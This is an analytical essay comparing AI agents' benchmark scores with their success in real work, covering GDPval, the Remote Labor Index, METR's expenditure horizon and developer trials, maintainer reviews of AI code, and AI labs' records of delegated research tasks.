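GPT-5's win rate on GDPval was more than 20 times its completion rate on the Remote Labor Index, partly because the two tests involve different kinds of files. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has much more 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. Agents in 2025 were bad at inspecting and correcting visual work. Even on GDPval, 86% of GPT-5's PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues reduced this to 64% by telling the model to convert its pages to images and check them. Together with other changes to the prompt, this instruction raised the win rate by five percentage points.

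Whole projects also tend to have more requirements, and failing one of them can be enough for a client to reject the work. A floor plan has to match the sketch, use the right measurements, open in the client's software and agree with the 3D views. If the requirements are independent, the chances multiply, as they do for the steps of a long task:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 5 requirements | All of 20 requirements |
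|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same agent could do fairly well on single deliverables and almost never complete a project. A project score could also jump from about 1% to 36% while performance on each requirement improved only from 80% to 95%. The 16-fold rise on the Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 41.3%, may therefore reflect a much smaller improvement in the underlying skills.

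The standard of judgement probably explains less of the gap between the two tests. A deliverable can lose a comparison on GDPval and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the expert's, and preferred GPT-5's version in another 23% of cases. Adding these to its wins suggests that roughly 80% of its deliverables were acceptable. If GDPval had measured only acceptability, the gap would have been even wider. The Remote Labor Index is stricter than its reference to a reasonable client suggests, because it also involves comparing the work with a professional's.

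Missing context explains little of the difference between these tests, since both supply most of what the agent needs. GDPval puts the full context in the prompt, and the Remote Labor Index uses the brief and files provided by the person who did the original job. Missing context matters more when comparing either test with an ordinary job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

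Neither test includes work that requires talking to a client or colleague. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. The same caution reasonably applies to the 41.3% figure, since many freelancers spend part of a job finding out what the client wants, and in these projects somebody had already done that.

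### The expenditure horizon

Acceptance rates and win rates don't show how results depend on spending. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the person achieves more above it.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in a series of 82 records. The calculation has four steps:

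1. **Price the human work.** Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements took about 140 hours and sped up training by 9.8% in total, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and raised its estimates by 58% because they were too low for the records the contributors had described. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.
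2. **Run the agents.** Six models each started from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The money paid for the model and for the chips on which it ran experiments.
3. **Check the gains.** Training times vary from run to run, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their expenditure horizons are zero.
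4. **Find where the results are equal.** Claude Opus 4.8 had achieved a speed-up of about 1.3% by the time it had spent $3,300, and $3,300 of human work buys the same. Its expenditure horizon is therefore $3,300. GPT-5.5's is $2,300.

By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had reached only about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%.

Running a $3,000 agent three times does not produce three times the improvement. METR explains why by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none within reach of a second agent of the same kind. People work more slowly but can reach higher branches.

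### What a budget captures

The expenditure horizon counts partial progress. If the test had been to make training 4% faster, all six models would have failed, and the results would not have shown that Opus 4.8 was making real progress while Opus 4.1 was not. METR's continuous score can therefore distinguish between models in fewer runs.

It also includes the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending and which a measure of human time alone would omit. Redwood Research calculated from METR's time-horizon data that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. That figure covers the computing cost of successful runs on tasks with a fixed pass mark. On the speedrun, the agents kept paying for experiments after the easy gains had run out. An agent that costs far less than a person on a specified task can therefore still be poor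 value for an open-ended search.

The dollar figures are fragile, however, because nobody knows the price of a 1% human improvement very accurately. METR repeated the calculation with two other prices:

| Cost of a 1% human improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the price by a factor of ten changes Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon by a factor of 120. METR says the order of the models is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest price. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on each run, so it relies on an assumption about what the agent would have gained with more money.

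The estimated price of the human work may well be too low. One contributor said that he had spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about the speedrun and discussing ideas, in addition to the hours he counted for particular records. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six improvements. Including this time would raise the estimate and lengthen the agents' horizons.

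Some earlier records already included AI-generated improvements, so other agents may have made some of the easy gains before the test began, which would make the horizons too short. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, so horizons based on usable work would be shorter.

All of these figures come from one contest, in which progress had been unusually regular, and METR tested agents only on their own. A researcher who uses an agent for the easy gains and then takes over might do better than either alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which had come out by the time of its report. Even $3,300 is small beside the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates had gone into the contest, so the low horizons are good evidence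 that autonomous agents had contributed little to it by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about AI research as a whole.

An expenditure horizon exists only while agents run out of ideas faster than people do. If an agent stayed ahead of people at every budget, the two curves would never cross, and METR would have to report the agent's cost per 1% improvement, as it already does for people. If agents stayed ahead at every budget across all of frontier AI research, that would meet many laboratories' definitions of automated AI research.

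## Whether human judges and field trials confirm the test results

A program scores most of the tasks behind METR's horizons, but people who receive real work usually want more than a correct result. In software, people and agents submit work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else reviews before merging them into the project. Researchers can therefore check how often reviewers would accept work that passes automatic tests.

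### Working code that nobody could merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent never saw the automatic tests the maintainers had written, and it passed them 38% of the time.

METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and scored it holistically, meaning that they judged whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard:

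| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji. The agent's version worked just like the maintainer's, but it was wordier, didn't use an existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

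METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for attempts that had passed the tests. A maintainer who needs 78 minutes to do a task alone and 42 to repair the agent's version saves time only if instructing the agent and finding its mistakes take less than 36 minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to what the suite predicts. The result may be slightly better than predicted, because these task lengths are based on maintainers' times, while METR's suite uses times from newcomers, who take longer. The agent made the code work about as often as expected but fell short on the other things a maintainer requires.

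Four passing attempts are a very small sample, however. Even if maintainers would accept half of all such changes, they would reject all four about one time in 16. The judges were also METR staff, and both projects have higher standards than most software.

### Maintainers as judges

METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March 2026, in which four maintainers of three widely used Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR told them to ignore missing tests, the fault that all four passing attempts shared in the earlier study.

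Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, and acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment the difference is 35 points, so nearly a third of it reflects how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were with any change, whether written by a human or an AI.

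Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many that now worked were still badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

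METR also calculated 50% horizons from both kinds of score:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons differ so much because, on a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, a drop in success from 60% to 36% shortens the 50% horizon more than fivefold. METR considers it well established that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but the exact ratios are uncertain because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified have similar lengths. The ratio in this table ranges from 2 for one model to about 20 for another, so dividing every horizon by six or seven would be a mistake.

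The study also can't settle whether the gap is growing, as Naam argues it is. The rate at which maintainers accepted the work rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when METR includes only models that led the field when released.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and does not claim that the models could not produce mergeable work. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that the tests in these benchmarks often check for one particular solution, because their authors wrote them to validate a specific change. METR found that the tests had rejected a valid solution in only 1 of 27 issues, but it had not chosen those issues at random.

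This problem persists with newer models. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best score in June 2026 was 13.4% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition that grades code changes by maintainers' criteria. That figure alone can't show how far tests and reviewers disagree, because hard tasks lower both test scores and reviewers' scores.

### Research graded by the people who did it first

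A pull request can fail on polish even when its idea is sound, but in research, finding a good idea is much of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect that the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. The papers' original authors graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

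Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, where 1 was the lowest score. They criticised the choice of data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing that was very hard to understand.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Staff had to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but they did none of the engineering. When asked before the results came in, 9 of the 11 project collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

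The research failed because the agents made poor decisions about what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Reviews by other AI models identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

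Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The model spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and again made no novel contribution.

These rejections are consistent with METR's horizons. The original papers took months of work. If a three-month project takes 500 hours, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and Claude Opus 4.5's slope would succeed about 12% of the time, so both attempts would be likely to fail. Each agent faced only one question from its paper, which shortens the task, but probably not by enough to make success likely.

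The unspent money makes it less likely that the agents merely needed more time. A person with half the budget left and a string of rejections would probably have tried another approach. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar set-up with an older model built and released an iPhone app without help, so the agents seem to struggle with open-ended research rather than with long projects in general.

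Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But they released the reviews, the code, and whatever logs they could. The faults in the papers were also obvious. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have been enough for rejection.

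### METR's trial with experienced developers

An agent that can't finish a job may still save time for a person working alongside it. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers with an average of five years' experience on their own projects listed 246 tasks they meant to do, averaging two hours each. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task.

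Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor, so the slowdown applies to the tools of that time. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to later models or other kinds of software work. The trial is still good evidence that people can be off by about 40 percentage points when they estimate how much AI helps them, which matters for every later estimate based on users' reports.

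METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group. METR also considers both estimates unreliable because the trial's design had stopped working.

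The design requires developers to do half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the result. A developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is 11%.

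METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR concludes that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much. Outside analysis can't recover the results for tasks that developers kept out of the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the same pattern holds for the missing tasks, the true effect is larger than the trial's, as METR suspects. METR is considering shorter and better-paid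 experiments, and trials that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Studies based on records of finished work avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. Before autonomous agents were common, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Data from 2026 show far larger effects.

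In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month.

Not all of that rise came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they attributed an increase of about 46% to AI use. The increase was small at first, and most of it came as people used the tools more. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues reasonably argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the size of the gain remains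 uncertain.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting up their work. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain why the developers in METR's first trial, who worked on large and mature projects, gained nothing.

The company's total volume of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. Much of the checking then moved to software:

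| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But code can become harder to maintain for years before anyone has to reverse a change. The company also had favourable conditions for using AI, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

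### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the software that developers release to users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with similarly active developers from a year earlier. For those who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, the estimated effect shrinks at nearly every stage:

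| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. For a single stage with equal weights (an assumption made here for simplicity), the formula is

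*output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)*

If human effort stays at 1 and code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26, so better coding agents would then add almost nothing until something also speeds up the human part of the work.

Human review can't explain the whole decline, though. The largest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, occurs between lines and commits, before a reviewer normally sees the work. Some of the extra lines probably come from longer code for the same work. Counting releases also gives a large update the same weight as a small one, so 1.3 may understate how much new software reached users.

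Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen on three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people take time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

Inferring research progress from code raises the same difficulty. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a METR note that gives his own opinion, calculates that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The GitHub figures cast doubt on whether the new code is as concise.

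### Overstated ability or limited capacity

AI systems may do much better on tests than in everyday work because the tests overstate their ability. The ability may instead be real but have little effect because review is slow, people have to coordinate with each other and demand is limited.

METR's study with maintainers is the clearest evidence that tests overstate ability. The maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. A shortage of reviewers can't explain this, because the maintainers were paid by the hour and had no backlog to clear. However, the study covers only models up to September 2025, and its agents could not revise their work.

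Limited capacity looks like the better explanation for the company that He and colleagues studied. Its developers produced more changes than its reviewers could read, and when people stopped reading many of them, the immediate signs of trouble did not increase. Demirer and colleagues' results fit either explanation, since releases could lag because people are busy or because much of the new code isn't worth releasing.

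The two explanations also overlap, because flawed work takes longer to check, so overstated ability can create a shortage of reviewers. AI-written changes at He and colleagues' company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, though they needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds.

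For coding in late 2025, the evidence suggests that a large part of the gap arose because tests overstated ability, since much of it remained when the maintainers' study removed the capacity limits. Limited checking capacity could explain more of the gap in 2026, because output has grown much faster than the number of people who check it. The available data from that year are observational and use crude measures of quality.

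An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by doubling human review time in randomly chosen teams while leaving their AI tools unchanged. If a shortage of review time was limiting releases, reviewers would approve most of the backlog with few corrections, and releases would increase. If the tests overstate AI ability, reviewers would spend the extra hours on repairs and rejections, and releases would barely increase. If releases increased but the number of users didn't, that would suggest limited demand. None of these studies varied review time, but a company with a backlog of AI-written changes could run the experiment within a few months.

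## What laboratories' records of delegated work show

AI companies use agents in their own research and can review records of what staff asked the agents to do and how the work turned out. Unlike tests, these records cover tasks whose results somebody needed. But staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rates depend on those choices as well as on the agents' ability.

OpenAI has released the most detailed records, in its posts of 6 September and 18 November 2026.

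### How OpenAI estimates success

For the September figures, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reads and sorts records of work. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and compared success rates between groups. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the records include a lot of engineering work.

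The task lengths are estimates, not measured times, and they could be far from the true values. In its NanoGPT study, METR found that a language model had underestimated human effort, so it raised the model's figures by 58%. If OpenAI's estimates were too low by the same proportion, a task recorded as taking two hours would take more than three.

The November figures use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so they aren't a direct continuation of the September series. A task also counts as a success only if the agent completed it without human intervention, which excludes tasks where a researcher corrected the agent once and then got exactly what they wanted.

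This choice makes a big difference on long tasks. In the six months covered by the September post, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved an intervention, so total successes were more than double the unaided ones. If that share held in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, they completed more than 26% in total.

### From March to October

| Estimated human time | Success without intervention, March | October |
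|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long. So at success rates in this range, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. These rates cover 1 August to 18 October:

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
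|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and those for technical questions and environments from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The categories vary in breadth, and some may overlap.

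The best and worst kinds of work differ by 54 percentage points, while the two length bands in October differ by only 11. The kind of work is therefore probably a better guide to what to delegate than its length, as with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Length may still explain part of the 54-point gap, if checking on a training run usually takes much less time than writing serving code.

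With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers delegate only serving tasks in March, the overall rate is 25%. If 40% of the tasks they delegate in October are monitoring and the rest are serving, the rate is 47%.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, and its September post shows some signs of this. The post sorts the agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities. Between January and August, the categories that grew most included technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work that agents do best. That analysis counts tokens rather than tasks, so it can't show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from the change in the mix of work. The doubling in both length bands probably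 also reflects some real improvement.

People mostly still chose the goals. In August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people.

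### A real-work horizon from two points

A real-work horizon is a time horizon calculated from tasks that people delegated in their own jobs. It can be roughly estimated from the two October success rates with the same kind of curve that METR fits to its test results, but this is a calculation from two points and not a measurement.

1. **Place each band at its geometric midpoint.** For two to four hours this is √(2 × 4), or 2.83 hours. For four to eight hours it is 5.66 hours, exactly one doubling longer.
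2. **Find the slope.** A 46% success rate means odds of 0.85, whose natural logarithm is −0.16. A 35% success rate means odds of 0.54, with a logarithm of −0.62. The slope is the difference, 0.46 per doubling.
3. **Find the 50% horizon.** At even odds the logarithm is zero. Getting from −0.16 to zero takes 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.35 of a doubling, so the horizon is 2.83 hours shortened by 0.35 of a doubling, or about 2.2 hours.
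4. **Find the 80% horizon.** Odds of 4 to 1 have a logarithm of 1.39, which is 3.0 doublings below the 50% horizon. That gives about 16 minutes.

The 50% horizon is close to the lower band, so it is fairly well supported. The 80% horizon is much less so, because it lies far below both bands. Changing the success rate in the longer band by three percentage points shows the difference:

| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
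|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes |
| 35% (reported) | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 38% | 2.0 hours | 7 minutes |

Better results on long tasks shorten the estimated 80% horizon here, the same quirk that METR noticed in its own fits.

The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. METR's tests showed the same pattern in 2025. Agents had some success with longer tasks, but the tasks people could confidently hand over were hardly any longer.

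### The "research intern"

In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that take people days. In October, its agents still completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks on their own. Extending the October curve gives success rates of about 30% for a task of one eight-hour day and about 17% for one of three days.

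These statements are compatible for three reasons. First, "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that finishes one in six three-day tasks can carry out some three-day tasks. Second, the definition covers only well-defined tasks, while researchers' everyday requests include vague ones. Third, "under human direction" allows for interventions, which the November success rates exclude.

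A human intern would also need help with some three-day tasks, but a supervisor would want to know how often the intern gets stuck and how long it takes to put things right. OpenAI's announcement includes neither figure, so the claim is weak, though not false. It could be checked with success rates for well-defined tasks of two or three days and the number of interventions in each.

OpenAI's staff value the agents despite these failure rates. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of output, because METR's first trial with developers showed that people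 can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

Delegating a task that will probably fail can still make sense. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and it takes 20 minutes to write the request and check the result. With a 35% chance of success, the researcher spends 20 minutes to save an average of 126. Delegation would save time on average at any success rate above about 6%. This assumes that failures are easy to spot, but TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

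### Google's single chart

Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes.

The nine-minute figure shouldn't be used to rank Google's agents against OpenAI's, because the two companies' staff delegate different work. Naam's own figure for OpenAI, 16 minutes, is also adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. That figure matches the two-point estimate above partly by coincidence, because the estimate has no such adjustment. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

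Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. That is roughly what we would expect if agents were dependable only on tasks of a few minutes.

### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) covers a much wider range of work. It analyses conversations on Claude.ai, used mostly by consumers, and use of Anthropic's programming interface, mostly by businesses. In the January edition, Claude generally succeeded at the tasks people gave it, but less often at tasks that would take a human longer. The decline seen in horizon tests therefore also appears outside software and outside tests.

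The level of success is harder to compare. Anthropic notes that Claude's effective time horizons might differ from those in a study with a consistent set of tasks (quoted in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index*, 2026). One reason is that people can break a complex task into smaller steps and respond to each result, according to Learn Anthropic, an unofficial summary.

For example, a lawyer might draft a 30-page contract with Claude over an afternoon, correcting each clause before asking for the next. In a usage record, this could count as one successful task representing several days' work. METR would count it as many short tasks, because the lawyer divided the work and made sure the clauses fitted together. Horizons calculated from conversations like this will be longer than the tasks the model can complete on its own.

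Anthropic also found that as tasks get more complex, the speed-up from using Claude rises more sharply than the success rate falls. People therefore have good reason to try longer tasks even though more of them fail, and the same reasoning applies to OpenAI's researchers.

### Anthropic's own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and it presents evidence from inside the company instead. According to a summary by gentic.news, Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points to 76% in May 2026. Five months later, OpenAI's rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, less than half as high. The two rates are hard to compare because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI grouped them by how long they would take. A difference in whether people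 helped during the tasks could also account for a gap this large.

Anthropic also took points in real research sessions and compared the next step a model would take with the one a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is some evidence of improvement in the judgement whose absence spoiled the two research papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned from agents. But picking a better next step in a session someone else has set up is a much narrower task than deciding what to study, or noticing after a week that the whole approach is wrong.

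Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures delegated scope more directly. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The article also gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs and tests it, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

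Infobae notes that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously, so a 26% share doesn't mean that Claude does a quarter of the research alone. The index also isn't a success rate, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% or 46%.

The index can rise quickly because it counts a kind of task only once AI does most of the work. Suppose a company's work consists of four equally large kinds of task, and an AI can do 45% of each. The index is then zero. If the AI improves to 55% on one kind, the index jumps to 25%, although the average portion of a task it can do has risen only from 45% to 47.5%. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is therefore compatible with steady improvement in the underlying ability. The index could also level off for a while if the remaining kinds of task are well below the threshold.

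None of these figures measures the overall pace of research. After reviewing Anthropic's internal evidence, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

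A large speed-up is possible even if most long delegated tasks fail. Agents can run in parallel, and their successes may remove delays that used to hold up other work. For example, OpenAI reports that attendance fell at several teams' office hours, where staff went for help with failing experiments, and that one team stopped holding them.

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam argues that charts of test horizons badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work. At 80% success, he puts the test horizon at 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google.

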